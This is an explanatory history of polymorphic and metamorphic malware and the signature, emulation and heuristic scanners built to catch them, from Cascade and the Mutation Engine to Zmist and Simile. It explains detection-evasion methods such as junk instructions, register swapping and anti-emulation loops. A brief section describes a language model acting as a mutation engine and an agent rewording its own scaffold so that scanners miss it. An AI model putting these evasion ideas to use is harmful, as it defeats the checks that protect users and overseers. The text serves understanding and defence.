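# Polymorphic and metamorphic malware and the limits of signature-based containment

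## How scanners recognise malware, and how code can change its appearance

Malware is any program that someone plants on a computer to steal data, destroy it or disrupt the machine's work. A virus is malware that copies itself into other files, and a worm spreads by itself from machine to machine over a network. Antivirus programs first recognised malware by its appearance. An analyst studied one copy and noted a pattern in it, and the scanner searched other files for the same pattern. Polymorphic and metamorphic malware undermines this method by changing its own code each time it copies itself. How badly it does so depends on the pattern the scanner uses and on how much of the code changes.

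### Hashes, byte strings and rules

A program on disk is a sequence of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that analysts write as two hexadecimal digits. As an example, a harmless file can stand in for malware. It contains the bytes 54 45 41 50 4F 54, which spell TEAPOT in ASCII, and later the words SAUCER and SPOON. Real patterns cover machine instructions as well as text, but the matching works the same way.

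The strictest method compares hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from the whole file, and two different files practically never share one. Hashes therefore cause almost no false positives, which are harmless programs or events that a defender wrongly flags as malicious. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a review for the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, puts the number at "effectively nil" with a suitable function. The weakness is that changing any byte gives the file a completely different hash. The manual of ClamAV, an open-source scanner, calls file hashes the easiest method and restricts them to "static malware".

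A signature is a pattern that a scanner uses to recognise known malware, even when the rest of the file differs. The simplest kind is a string of bytes, such as 54 45 41 50 4F 54 (TEAPOT in ASCII), which the scanner looks for anywhere in the file. Wildcards let a signature match variations of the string. In ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format*, two question marks stand for any byte, so 54 45 ?? 50 4F 54 matches both TEAPOT and TEXPOT. Other symbols allow a gap of variable length.

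Analysts can also combine several strings in one rule. YARA, a tool for writing such rules, lets them join strings with "and", "or" and "not", count how often a string occurs, or add a condition on file size. A rule for the pretend malware might require any two of the three words. The table shows how well each method works as someone edits the file.

| Edit to the file | Hash | TEAPOT, exact | TEAPOT, any third letter | Any two of three words |
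|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one byte at the end | fails | matches | matches | matches |
| Make SAUCER and SPOON trade places | fails | matches | matches | matches |
| Turn TEAPOT into TEXPOT | fails | fails | matches | matches |
| Turn TEAPOT into TEAAPOT | fails | fails | fails | matches |
| Turn TEAPOT into BEAPOT and SAUCER into SAUCEP | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The looser patterns survive more edits, but none survives an editor who knows what the pattern is and changes enough of it.

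### From a caught sample to a blocked copy

Signature-based containment starts when somebody catches a sample, usually after the malware has reached a victim. The best-documented account of what happens next comes from inside the antivirus company Symantec. *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, by Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, describes a response group there that received samples from customers and competitors.

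Static analysis examines a program without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its guide to malware incidents that dynamic analysis is sometimes much faster, and recommends doing it on an isolated test machine. It also warns that some malware can detect such an environment and change its behaviour.

The analyst then writes the signature. Park (2006), in *Cooperative heuristics*, wrote that a person must do this for each new piece of malware and each new variant, and that even then the scanner has no information about what the malware does or why it is malicious. Griffin and colleagues tried to automate the work with a system named Hancock, which examined every 48-byte sequence of code in the samples and discarded those likely to cause false positives.

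As a first line of defence, Hancock estimated how likely each sequence was to occur in clean software. The estimate rested on counts of short byte sequences in a large collection of harmless programs. From these counts the system derived the probability of each byte given the four before it, and multiplied the 48 probabilities together:

P(sequence) = p(b₁) × p(b₂ | b₁) × … × p(b₄₈ | b₄₄ b₄₅ b₄₆ b₄₇)

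Hancock rejected a candidate if the product exceeded a threshold. It also rejected code from known software libraries, since harmless programs use the same libraries. Finally, it discarded any remaining candidates that appeared in very dissimilar malware files, because code shared by unrelated malware probably comes from a library too. The team settled on a length of 48 bytes by trial, as a compromise. Shorter signatures would have covered more malware but caused more false positives.

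The next step is testing. Symantec regularly ran its signatures against several terabytes of clean programs, and testing manually written signatures took several hours. The company then had to deliver the result to hundreds of millions of users, several dozen times a day. Delivery also needs protection, because an attacker who could alter the signature file could stop the scanner from detecting malware. According to Cisco, which maintains ClamAV's signatures, they are therefore distributed in a digitally signed container. An updating program on each machine downloads them.

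Once the scanner has the signature, it checks each file against it when the user downloads, opens or runs the file. If the file matches, the scanner removes the malware or, if it can't, quarantines the file. NIST mentions that one vendor may have a signature ready several hours before another, and during those hours the second vendor's customers have no signature protection against the malware.

### The assumption behind the cycle

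Analysing one copy helps defenders catch the next only if the two resemble each other. An invariant is a feature that stays the same across all versions, so a defender can recognise it. Anyone who writes a signature is assuming that particular bytes are invariant. Paine and colleagues give the simplest case. If an attacker uses the same file throughout an attack, defenders can detect it everywhere with a single hash, but if the attacker varies the file, they have to collect more samples from other infected machines.

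Matching known files often works because many attackers do not bother to change them. Paine and colleagues warn against writing off fragile indicators for that reason. They cite APT33, a hacking group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. British, American and Australian agencies still thought it worthwhile to include eight file hashes in their joint advisory on the group in November 2021.

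Loosening signatures to cover every likely variant increases the risk of false matches. If the bytes in a file were random, a fixed string of six bytes would match at any given position with a probability of one in 256⁶, or about one in 280 trillion. Replacing a byte with a wildcard makes an accidental match 256 times more likely. With three wildcards, the probability rises to one in 16.8 million, and a random file of 17 megabytes would contain about one false match.

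Signatures match harmless programs more often than they would if code were random. Programmers use the same compilers and libraries, so identical stretches of code turn up in thousands of unrelated products, and nobody has a complete collection of harmless software to test against. Griffin and colleagues report that a technique for choosing signatures, which Symantec acquired from IBM in the mid-1990s, had worked well for IBM but led to many false positives at Symantec. Symantec's engineers believed this was because IBM's customers were mainly companies, whose software IBM could sample fairly well, while Symantec's home users ran a far wider range of programs. Their explanation does not come from a controlled comparison, but it fits the arithmetic.

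Symantec required a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at that limit, a machine with ten thousand harmless programs would have ten of them wrongly blocked or deleted. Konstantinou (2008) points out in *Metamorphic Virus* that customers abandon a scanner that does this often. Combining several weak patterns in one rule helps, because harmless files seldom contain all of them, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Paine and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the more specific an indicator is, the more fragile it is, and add that researchers have yet to work out the exact relation.

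A malware writer can change the code's appearance in any way that keeps it working. Defenders can widen a signature to catch more of these variants, but only until it starts to match harmless software.

### Four degrees of change

Editing a file by hand before each attack is slow, so malware writers automated it. Their methods differ in how much of the program changes from copy to copy.

Encryption is the mildest way for malware to change its appearance. The malware consists of a scrambled body and a decryptor, a short routine that restores the body when the program starts. A common method is XOR, an operation that combines each byte with a key and undoes itself when applied again. With the key 01, TEAPOT becomes UD@QNU. A different key gives a different result, so a string from the body no longer works as a signature. A one-byte key gives little protection, since there are only 256 of them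 and YARA can search for a string under all of them at once. The decryptor is a greater weakness. It has to run before anything else, so it cannot itself be scrambled, and in a merely encrypted virus it is the same in every copy. Scanners can match it, but Konstantinou points out that several viruses may share one decryptor, so the scanner cannot tell which of them it has found or repair the file safely, and that some harmless programs contain similar routines.

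Oligomorphic malware (from the Greek for "few forms") uses one of a limited set of decryptors. Konstantinou describes a case with 96 decryptor patterns. An analyst could in principle list them all, but detecting the malware by its decryptor alone is no longer practical.

Polymorphic malware removes the limit by carrying a mutation engine, which writes a new decryptor for each copy. The decryptors use different instructions, but they all decrypt the same underlying body. An engine can produce millions of different decryptors, and the more elaborate engines can produce billions.

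Metamorphic malware changes its body too. Its engine rewrites the whole program with each copy, for instance by reordering instructions or replacing them with equivalent ones, so no constant body appears even in memory. In the table, D stands for the decryptor and B for the body.

| Degree | One copy | Another copy | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | D + B under key 1 | D + B under key 2 | the decryptor; the body after decryption |
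| Oligomorphic | D₃ + B under key 1 | D₇ + B under key 2 | the stock of decryptors; the body after decryption |
| Polymorphic | new D + B under key 1 | another new D + B under key 2 | the body after decryption |
| Metamorphic | B in one wording | B in another wording | what the program does |

Polymorphic code always decrypts itself in memory into the same form, which Beaucamps (2007) calls a major drawback in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*. A defender who lets the program run far enough, for example by emulating it in a simulated processor, can then detect the decrypted code with an ordinary byte-string signature. With metamorphic code, the same procedure only reveals another variant.

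Sources use the term "metamorphic" somewhat differently. Konstantinou describes metamorphic viruses as having no decryptor, while Beaucamps treats them as an advanced kind of polymorphic virus and notes that they often add encryption. Both distinguish them from other polymorphic viruses by whether the body's own code changes between copies.

### Detection and containment

Detection means recognising malware, while containment means stopping it from spreading or acting further. NIST treats these as two separate aims of containment because stopping the spread does not guarantee that the malware stops acting. Malware on a disconnected machine can go on destroying files, and some malware is built to overwrite the disk when it loses its connection.

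NIST sorts containment methods into four groups: asking users to identify and isolate infected machines, using automated detection, switching off services that the malware uses, and cutting network connections. Automated detection includes antivirus signatures and filters that block emails with a known subject line or attachment. NIST notes that such filters help only while the malware has static characteristics. Switching off an email server, by contrast, stops a worm that travels by email whatever its code looks like, and an organisation can isolate a whole section of a network without knowing which machines in it are infected.

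A change in the code's appearance can defeat signature detection while some containment methods still work. Some continuous defences also don't rely on matching known code. Behavioural detection flags a program by what it does when it runs, and allowlisting lets only approved programs run. Blunter methods, such as closing a service or a network, stop everyone's work along with the malware, and NIST expects most organisations to tolerate the most drastic measures only briefly. Signatures became popular partly because they interrupt almost nobody when they work.

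### Language models and agents

A language model can serve as a mutation engine, in place of a routine that a virus writer composed by hand. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Because program code is also text, the model can write and reword code. Its model weights are the learned numbers that make it up, stored in a file. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can act on computers and respond to the results. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: ordinary program code, written instructions called prompts, and files that serve as memory.

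Some of these parts are easier to change than others. An agent with access to its own scaffold can reword it like any other text. The weights are usually a very large file that stays byte-for-byte identical until someone retrains or converts it, so a hash can recognise an unaltered copy. But many agents send their requests over the network to a model that runs elsewhere, so a scanner on the local disk will find only the scaffold.

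## Polymorphic viruses and the emulators built to catch them, 1987 to 1999

The first viruses that infected program files on the IBM PC made exact copies of themselves, so a scanner could find every copy of a virus by searching for a single byte string. Nachenberg, an engineer at Symantec, calls the early scanners "glorified string-searching programs" in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), his account of how virus writers and antivirus companies responded to each other.

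The early scanners' main problem was speed. Searching hundreds of kilobytes for hundreds of strings took a long time on a 4.77-megahertz processor, so antivirus companies narrowed the search. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program and were shorter than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could catch nearly all of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners began at the program's entry point, the first instruction the processor executes. They followed any jumps from there and searched only the code where the jumps ended.

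### Cascade and the fixed decryptor

Cascade was one of the first viruses to encrypt its body. Beaucamps dates it to 1988, while some other histories give 1987. Ször and Ferrie (2001) point out in *Hunting for Metamorphic* that Cascade's decryptor stayed the same in every copy, so scanners could match the decryptor instead of the body.

Scanners could detect most encrypted viruses by looking for their decryptors. According to Nachenberg, these usually contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and many researchers could name the virus from its decryptor alone. But signatures this short were more likely to match harmless programs or the wrong virus.

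Symantec's engineers therefore added a second check, called x-raying. When a scanner found a doubtful match, it tried to break the encryption directly, on the assumption that the virus used one of a few simple methods. The TEAPOT example shows why this was often easy. XOR with the key 01 turns TEAPOT into UD@QNU, and the key 02 turns it into VGCRMV. Guessing that the first letter stands for T gives a key, which the scanner can test on the other five letters. The scanner can also work without the key, because combining two neighbouring bytes by XOR cancels a key that both share. T with E, U with D and V with G all give 11 in hexadecimal, so a recognisable pattern remains even though the encryption has changed every byte.

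### From 1260 to the Mutation Engine

Virus writers next began to vary the decryptor, so scanners could no longer rely on a fixed string from either the decryptor or the body. The first virus of this kind, 1260, appeared in 1990. The trade journal Virus Bulletin reported in December 1992 that a specialist had responded to its appearance with the word "Impossible". The virus belonged to a family by Mark Washburn, who, according to Beaucamps, built on Cascade and an older virus named Vienna.

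Writing such a virus took skill. The virus needed a mutation engine to compose a new decryptor from parts known to work, along with a matching encryption routine. Nachenberg explains that if a virus altered its own instructions at random, most of the altered copies would crash and reveal the infection. Most engines were far more complex than the viruses that carried them.

In late 1991 or early 1992, a Bulgarian virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger removed this obstacle for others by releasing the Mutation Engine, or MtE. It was a ready-made component of about 2 kilobytes that they could link into their own viruses, and it came with documentation and a demonstration virus. *Mutation Engine Report* (Yetiser, 1992) compares it to a library routine that a programmer calls when needed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, published in May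 1992, describes an earlier virus of his that overwrote random parts of the disk, so that weeks or months could pass before the user noticed.

The first virus to use the Mutation Engine, Pogue, appeared in January 1992. A later introduction to Yetiser's report counts 33 such viruses. Other virus writers also released competing engines in 1992.

Viruses that shared the Mutation Engine also gave defenders a common target. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (May 1992) reports that the researcher Joe Wells could detect them by concentrating on the engine. The British antivirus developer Alan Solomon, who had also analysed its code, told the newspaper that "the Mutation Engine is not a threat", but added that polymorphic viruses in general were "a major pain".

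### How a few choices multiply

Yetiser, an antivirus developer, found that MtE exploited the many ways a PC processor can do the same calculation. Processors hold the values they are using in a few storage slots called registers, and one register can often replace another. The engine also wrote the same operation in different ways, varied the decryptor's length and scattered redundant instructions through it.

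A simplified decryptor shows how quickly such choices multiply. Suppose it needs six steps. Three of them load the address of the encrypted body, its length and the key. The remaining three form a loop that decrypts a byte, moves to the next byte and repeats until the body is finished. An engine then has four kinds of choice:

- It can put the three loading steps in any order, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements.
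- It can keep the address in any of four registers and the key in any of three others, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 combinations.
- It can write the move to the next byte in 3 ways, for instance by adding one or by adding two and subtracting one.
- Before each of the six steps it can insert one of nine junk instructions, which have no useful effect, or nothing at all. That gives 10⁶, or one million, combinations.

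Together these make 6 × 12 × 3 × 1,000,000 = 216 million decryptors. If the engine may insert up to two junk instructions before each step, each of the six places has 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 possibilities, and the total rises to about 123 trillion. Nachenberg put the output of the more complex real engines at "billions of billions of billions".

Most of the variety in the example comes from junk instructions and the choice of registers. A detection program that skips the junk and accepts any register has only 6 × 3 = 18 patterns left to recognise. Real engines are harder to analyse, but the same approach worked on MtE. Yetiser sorted MtE's output into four types, one of which made up 91% of the copies, and found that three short algorithms and one string covered all four.

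The string was for the 5.5% of cases in which MtE produced a decryptor that decrypted nothing and left the virus in plain text. These copies still worked, and their offspring were encrypted again.

Nachenberg says a trained researcher had to analyse each polymorphic engine thoroughly and write a separate detection program for it, and that these programs often slowed the scanner down. The programs were also prone to false positives, because the complex engines produced decryptors hard to tell from legitimate code.

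### Bontchev's tests in Hamburg

Antivirus companies soon announced that they could detect MtE. *The Engine that Kills! A Mutating Menance!* (Bishop, 1992), a newsletter chapter, quotes a statement of 11 May in which McAfee Associates told its users that they had "nothing to fear" from mutating viruses. Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, checked such claims by running each scanner against the same large set of files infected with MtE mutations. He counted the misses and failed any scanner that missed even one file.

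He published results in VIRUS-L Digest (June 1992), a moderated mailing list about viruses. The table also includes three earlier results that he discussed there. Its percentages are based on a set of 9,469 files.

| Scanner | Copies missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 92.1% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 93.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 99.86% |
| McAfee SCAN 89-B | 4 | 99.96% |
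| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 99.99% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 100% |
| Digital Dispatch's MtE detector | 0 | 100% |

An earlier version of FindVirus, Solomon's own product, missed one copy in thirteen at about the time he was saying the engine was no threat. An update in early June missed only one file in the whole set.

Bontchev wrote his message partly because someone had circulated a bulletin, apparently in McAfee's name, that advertised SCAN's result as 99.95% effectiveness. McAfee told him that it had not issued the bulletin. Bontchev did not dispute the count of four misses but objected that SCAN had failed. Detecting 90% of all known viruses might be acceptable, he argued, but a scanner that misses any copy of a particular virus does not detect that virus.

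Of the two programs with no misses, Digital Dispatch's detector looked only for MtE. Its developer told Bontchev that he had analysed the whole engine and worked out what it could generate. Bontchev did not know how the other program, UTScan, worked. It missed about 160 of some 1,300 other virus variants in his general collection, slightly more than SCAN did.

Ross Greenberg, whose scanner VIRx had missed 7 of 27 mutations in a preliminary test by Bontchev, replied on the same list that some of his own MtE samples seemed to ruin the programs they infected. Missing a copy would matter less if it could not run. But Yetiser found that MtE appeared to produce correct code in all cases, and Bontchev maintained that even copies with empty decryptors could spread.

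### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a scanner detects each copy with a probability of 99%, and a virus has infected 200 files on a computer. Each copy has a freshly generated decryptor, so one can treat the misses as independent. The probability of finding all 200 is then

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. On average the scanner misses two files, and one is enough to restart the infection. SCAN's rate in Hamburg was much better and would find all 200 copies about 92% of the time. With 2,000 infected files spread over an office, though, its chance of finding them all would be only 43%.

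Repeated cleaning can make things worse. Ször and Ferrie recall that most scanners in Bontchev's tests missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%, and warn that this share can build up to 100% on a system whose owner replaces the detected files from backups. They give no calculation, but a simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose a computer has 1,000 programs, the virus infects every clean one between scans, and it leaves infected ones alone. The first scan finds 900 copies, and the user replaces those files. The remaining 100 copies infect the 900 clean files again, and the second scan misses another 90. After n scans the undetected share is

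1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes 90% at the 22nd scan. Meanwhile the scanner reports 900 infections, then 810, then 729, so its owner would think that the infection was dying out.

A scanner can detect every sample in a test and still miss other copies of the virus. Yetiser tested SCAN 91, a later version, on 2,000 MtE copies, and it flagged all of them, though it gave 65 the wrong name. Bontchev reported that SCAN 91 still did not detect the virus reliably. Both findings can be true, because a scanner with SCAN 89-B's miss rate would detect all 2,000 samples about 43% of the time.

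Larger samples reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. A scanner that missed one form in 3,000 would still have about a 4% chance of passing a test with 9,469 files. Virus Bulletin asked in September 1992 whether even a million samples could guarantee detection of a virus with many billions of forms. The reliability of a test also depends on how the tester produces the samples. Yetiser notes that virus writers could supply their own random-number generator for MtE, and that the share of plain-text copies seemed to vary with the generator. A form that is rare in the test set could therefore be common in a virus that uses a different generator.

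Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, quotes Bontchev as conceding that his tests could prove a scanner unreliable but not reliable. Stolz thought reliability could be proved. A researcher would reconstruct the engine's algorithm, derive from it a manageable list of patterns covering every decryptor it can produce, and then prove that the detector recognises them all. He considered deriving the list the hardest step. The set of possible decryptors is finite, because the engine follows fixed rules from a finite number of starting states, but researchers would have to repeat the work for every new engine.

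### Making the virus decrypt itself

Emulation made most of this work unnecessary. The scanner runs the decryptor in an emulator, however varied its code is, and then searches memory for the constant virus body. Beaucamps credits the Russian researcher Eugene Kaspersky with working out the technique in 1992. Nachenberg wrote in January 1997 that several companies had built it into their scanners over the previous two years, under the name generic decryption.

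A scanner of this kind has three parts: an emulator that imitates the processor, an ordinary signature scanner, and a control module that decides how long to continue. It handles a suspect file as follows:

1. It loads the program into a simulated computer, where the program cannot affect the real machine.
2. The emulator executes the instructions one after another from the entry point. In an infected file, these soon lead to the decryptor.
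3. The decryptor writes the restored body into the simulated memory.
4. At intervals, the signature scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed.
5. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus. If not, the control module either continues the emulation or ends it.

In a simple example, one infected file contains UD@QNU and another contains VGCRMV, each behind a different decryptor. The emulator runs each decryptor in simulated memory, where both strings become TEAPOT, so a scanner can find both copies by searching for that one string. The emulator doesn't need to recognise either decryptor or break the encryption.

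Because the scanner now matched the virus body, it could use a longer, more specific signature, which made false positives less likely and let it identify the virus. Researchers no longer had to write a separate program for each polymorphic engine, and Nachenberg says the time needed to add detection for a new polymorphic virus fell from days or months to minutes or hours.

### When to stop

Most files are clean, so the control module must at some point stop emulating a program even though it has found no virus. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but scanning a computer with 2,000 programs would then take nearly seven days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but it would miss a virus whose decryptor began with enough junk instructions.

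The control module has to judge whether a program might still decrypt a virus if it ran longer. Nachenberg compares this choice to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop, and Fred Cohen had already shown in the 1980s that no algorithm can identify every virus without error. Scanners therefore relied on rules of thumb, and Nachenberg says researchers had not agreed on the best ones.

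Early rules for how long to emulate a file relied on telltale instruction sequences. Some of these suggested an ordinary program and ended the emulation early, while others resembled a decryptor and prolonged it. *Polymorphic virus detection module*, a Symantec patent from the 1990s, describes a system that replaced these guesses with information about each known mutation engine. The system ruled out known viruses one by one, some before emulation and others during it, and stopped emulating once none remained possible. This saved time on clean files, but it brought back some of the engine-by-engine analysis that emulation was supposed to avoid.

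### Attacks on the emulator

Virus writers exploited emulators' time limit. Beaucamps describes decryptors with useless loops long enough to outlast the emulation. The loop delayed the virus only once on a real machine, but the scanner had to allow for it in every file it checked. Some viruses decrypted themselves only on randomly chosen runs, so an emulator that saw one of the other runs found nothing, though the virus could not spread on those runs either. In other viruses, the infected program ran normally for a while before it reached the virus code, by which time the emulator might have stopped.

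A second group of tricks relied on differences between the emulator and a real processor. Nachenberg describes a decryptor that works on an older Intel chip, the 80286, but not on the later 80486. An emulator of the newer chip would fail to decrypt the virus, even though the virus could still infect the many older machines in use. Emulating each file once for every major type and revision of processor would take about 20 runs per file, which he considered unusable. *Processor emulator module having a variable pre-fetch queue size for program execution*, another Symantec patent, addresses a smaller difference, in how many instructions a processor reads ahead. That number can change the behaviour of a program that alters its own code, so the patented emulator could vary it.

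X-raying avoids all these tricks because it attacks the encrypted body without running the decryptor. But it depends on weak encryption and fails if the virus uses several layers or an unfamiliar method. Nachenberg also mentions separate detection programs as a fallback, which are practical for a few such viruses but not for many.

In 1999 a virus writer known as DarkMan released an engine that did not store the decryption key. The virus had to try keys until it found the right one, and an emulator would have to run the same search. Beaucamps says that this defeats emulation. But the search also delays the virus on a real machine, and the delay grows with the number of possible keys.

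### Detection without a known virus

Emulation still needed a signature for the decrypted body, so someone had to catch a sample first. Heuristic detection was meant to find new viruses by flagging suspicious traits. *Heuristic Anti-Virus*, an early paper on the method, starts by observing that experts can often judge a file within seconds. At a conference, its author showed the audience the first page of instructions from an MtE-infected file, and Bontchev identified it in about a second. Heuristic scanners were meant to automate this judgement.

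Two reports from 1992 suggest that heuristic scanning could detect unknown viruses. In an alert dated 4 May, *New Virus (PC)*, WVANDERC (1992) described a virus that seven major antivirus packages had failed to find or identify. F-Prot's heuristic mode flagged it but could not name it. A month later, a user at West Georgia College told VIRUS-L about another unknown virus. F-Prot's two signature modes and two other products had missed it, but F-Prot's heuristic mode warned that the file seemed to contain a virus that stayed in memory and infected other programs. Both cases are anecdotes from people who already knew that something was wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often heuristic scanning worked.

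They also leave out false alarms. Harmless programs may decrypt or unpack themselves at start-up, change other program files or stay in memory, just as viruses do. Suppose a heuristic scanner flags 90% of new viruses and only 0.5% of harmless programs. On a computer with 2,000 harmless programs and one infected file, it would raise about ten false alarms for each real detection. Ordinary signatures caused false alarms too. In June 1992 users reported that an update to Norton AntiVirus had flagged several commercial products as infected, including a Borland compiler and a typing tutor.

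Symantec later combined heuristics with emulation. *Dynamic Heuristic Method for Detecting Computer Viruses* (2001), a patent based on an application filed in September 1997, divides detection into three phases. The emulator first runs the code long enough for an encrypted virus to decrypt itself. It then explores parts of the code that the first run may have skipped. Finally, the scanner evaluates the suspicious behaviour it has observed. This method did not require a sample of the particular virus, but Symantec still had to decide how much suspicion justified an alarm.

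Yetiser recommended a different first line of defence, the integrity checker, which records a fingerprint of each program while it is clean and reports any later change. A file virus normally has to modify its host, so this works no matter what the virus looks like. But a participant on VIRUS-L described how a virus already active in memory could remove itself from each file as the checker read it, so that the file appeared unchanged. Adding checking code to a program could also break it. One user reported that Clipper 5.0, a programming tool, stopped working properly after McAfee's scanner added such code to the file. Ször and Ferrie say that integrity checkers never became as popular as scanners. Some DOS viruses had beaten them, and some people wrongly concluded that the approach was useless.

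### An invariant one layer down

Nachenberg concluded in 1997 that the battle against polymorphic viruses was "under control", though the wider contest was far from won. His main argument was that antivirus researchers could now deal in minutes or hours with elaborate engines that often took virus writers weeks or months to build. He gave no detection rates and worked for Symantec, which sold this technology, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But four years later Ször and Ferrie, also at Symantec, wrote that most products could by then handle polymorphic viruses relatively easily, even though some scanners had not survived the DOS era. They had little reason to play down the problem at that point.

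Detection still wasn't guaranteed. When virus writers moved to 32-bit Windows programs, scanners needed emulators that could run them. Some products that Ször and Ferrie tested missed copies of Win95/Memorial, although it had only 96 decryptor patterns, because the virus changed slowly and a few samples did not show its full range. The 1999 report from the Virus Test Center, where Bontchev had worked, still included special tests on many generations of six polymorphic viruses, including one based on MtE.

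String signatures had failed because scanners applied them to the part of the virus that changed. They worked again when applied to the decrypted body, no matter how many decryptors the virus writer added. By Ször and Ferrie's test, a virus is an ordinary polymorphic one if a scanner could, in principle, take a complete snapshot of its decrypted body at some moment during execution. In practice, a long enough fragment is sufficient. The method therefore works only if the body appears in memory before the emulator stops and is the same in every copy. Virus writers used long loops and unusual instructions to try to make the emulator stop before the body appeared. The metamorphic viruses that followed rewrote the body itself so that it differed between copies.

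## Metamorphic viruses, 1998 to 2004

Metamorphic viruses had no constant body for emulators to find. Igor Muttik, an antivirus researcher quoted by Ször and Ferrie, called them "body-polymorphics" because they varied the body the way older viruses had varied the decryptor.

Beaucamps traces metamorphism to the Tiny Mutation Compiler (TMC), a 1997 DOS virus that carried its own source code in encrypted form. Source code is the text from which a compiler builds a program. At each infection, TMC decrypted this text, added useless instructions, shuffled the parts and compiled the result. A Windows virus named Apparition also carried its source code but had to find a compiler on the victim's machine. The viruses that followed mostly rewrote their machine instructions directly, which is harder but requires neither source code nor a compiler.

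### From swapped registers to scattered instructions

A virus writer known as Vecna created Regswap in December 1998. Each copy ran the same instructions in the same order but used different registers. Ször and Ferrie compare two copies, one whose first instruction is the byte 5A and another whose first instruction is 58. Only the second hexadecimal digit depends on the register, so a scanner that accepts a wildcard for half a byte can search for 5? and match both.

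Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which are self-contained blocks of instructions. Ten subroutines can be arranged in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. But each subroutine stayed intact, so a string from inside one still worked as a signature.

Zperm, written by a Russian who called himself Zombie, appeared in June 2000. It cut its code into much smaller pieces, scattered them over a 64-kilobyte block of memory and linked them with jumps, so the processor still executed them in the original order. Twenty pieces can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Zperm also replaced some instructions with equivalents that consist of different bytes. For example, a program can set a register to zero by subtracting it from itself or by XORing it with itself. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could detect Zperm, either in the file or in memory.

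Zombie released the method for others to use as the Real Permutating Engine, and two virus writers used it in Bistro in October 2000. Bistro sometimes began with a block of useless code that ran for millions of steps to exhaust emulators. It also sometimes rewrote a 480-byte stretch of the program it infected, so a scanner could no longer restore that program exactly. Ször and Ferrie warned that if the infected program was itself a worm, this rewriting could accidentally create a new variant that scanners did not recognise.

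### Zmist inside the host program

Even with these viruses, a scanner still had some idea where to look, because most viruses took control at or near the program's entry point. Zmist, which Zombie published in early 2001, merged with the program instead. Ferrie and Ször (2001), in *Zmist Opportunities*, describe how it did so:

1. It read the whole program into memory and split it into single instructions, for which it set aside 32 megabytes.
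2. It moved some of these instructions apart and put its own code in the gaps.
3. It corrected every address that had shifted. If instruction 4 jumps to instruction 9 and the virus inserts three instructions between them, the jump must lead to instruction 12. A longer jump may take up more bytes, which shifts other addresses, so the virus repeated the corrections until nothing moved.
4. It wrote the rebuilt program in place of the original.

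In eight cases out of ten, Zmist inserted a polymorphic decryptor, split into islands of code linked by jumps. In one case out of ten, it inserted its rewritten body without encryption. In the remaining case, it only added jumps between the program's own instructions and did not insert the virus.

This undid much of what had made scanners fast. Zmist left the entry point unchanged, and in some copies nothing in the file pointed to the decryptor, so a scanner had to examine the entire program. An emulator could run the program for a long time without reaching the virus. Heuristic scanners looked for oddities such as code that overwrites itself, but Zmist decrypted its body into the program's data area, where writing is normal. Ferrie and Ször called it "the perfect anti-heuristics virus". However, if Zmist landed in a part of the program that nobody used, it never ran.

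### Simile and the metamorphic cycle

Simile, also known as MetaPHOR or Etap, appeared in early March 2002 in the virus writers' magazine 29A. *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) names its author as The Mental Driller. Like Zmist, it usually added an encrypted layer on top of its rewritten body. According to Beaucamps, it took control only when the infected program was about to exit, which helped it escape emulation.

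Its main contribution was a complete cycle for rewriting code, which *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) divides into five steps. Suppose one copy contains the instructions "set A to 0, add 7 to A, subtract 2 from A".

1. **Read.** The engine translates its machine code into an internal notation that is easier to manipulate.
2. **Simplify.** It deletes useless instructions and merges groups of instructions into shorter equivalents. The example becomes "set A to 5".
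3. **Rearrange.** It shuffles blocks of code and connects them with jumps.
4. **Expand.** It replaces simple instructions with randomly chosen, often longer equivalents, and picks new registers. The example might become "set C to 9, subtract 4 from C".
5. **Write out.** It translates the notation back into machine code for the new copy.

Without the shrinking step, the virus would keep growing. If expansion turned every instruction into two on average, the code would grow 1,024-fold in ten generations. A 5-kilobyte virus would reach 5 megabytes, and its victims would soon notice. If the engine halves the code before doubling it, the size stays about the same.

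Evol, a virus from July 2000, did not simplify its code. In *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, Lakhotia, Kapoor and Uday (2005) found that Evol's rules only lengthened the code, and that the virus reserved room for a new copy four times as long as the old one. Zperm needed no full simplifier because it removed old jumps and filler before adding new ones.

### What defenders could still recognise

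Defenders can use a simplifier too. Fiñones and Fernandez proposed that scanners reduce suspect code to a normal form, a standard version that all equivalent copies share. "Set A to 0, add 7, subtract 2" and "set C to 9, subtract 4" both reduce to "set a register to 5", which can serve as a signature. If the virus has scattered its code, the scanner first follows the jumps and lists the instructions in the order they would run. Fiñones and Fernandez considered this the perfect solution for Simile but very hard to implement. They gave no detection rates, and they recommended starting with checks that need less computation, because a scanner must do the same work on clean files.

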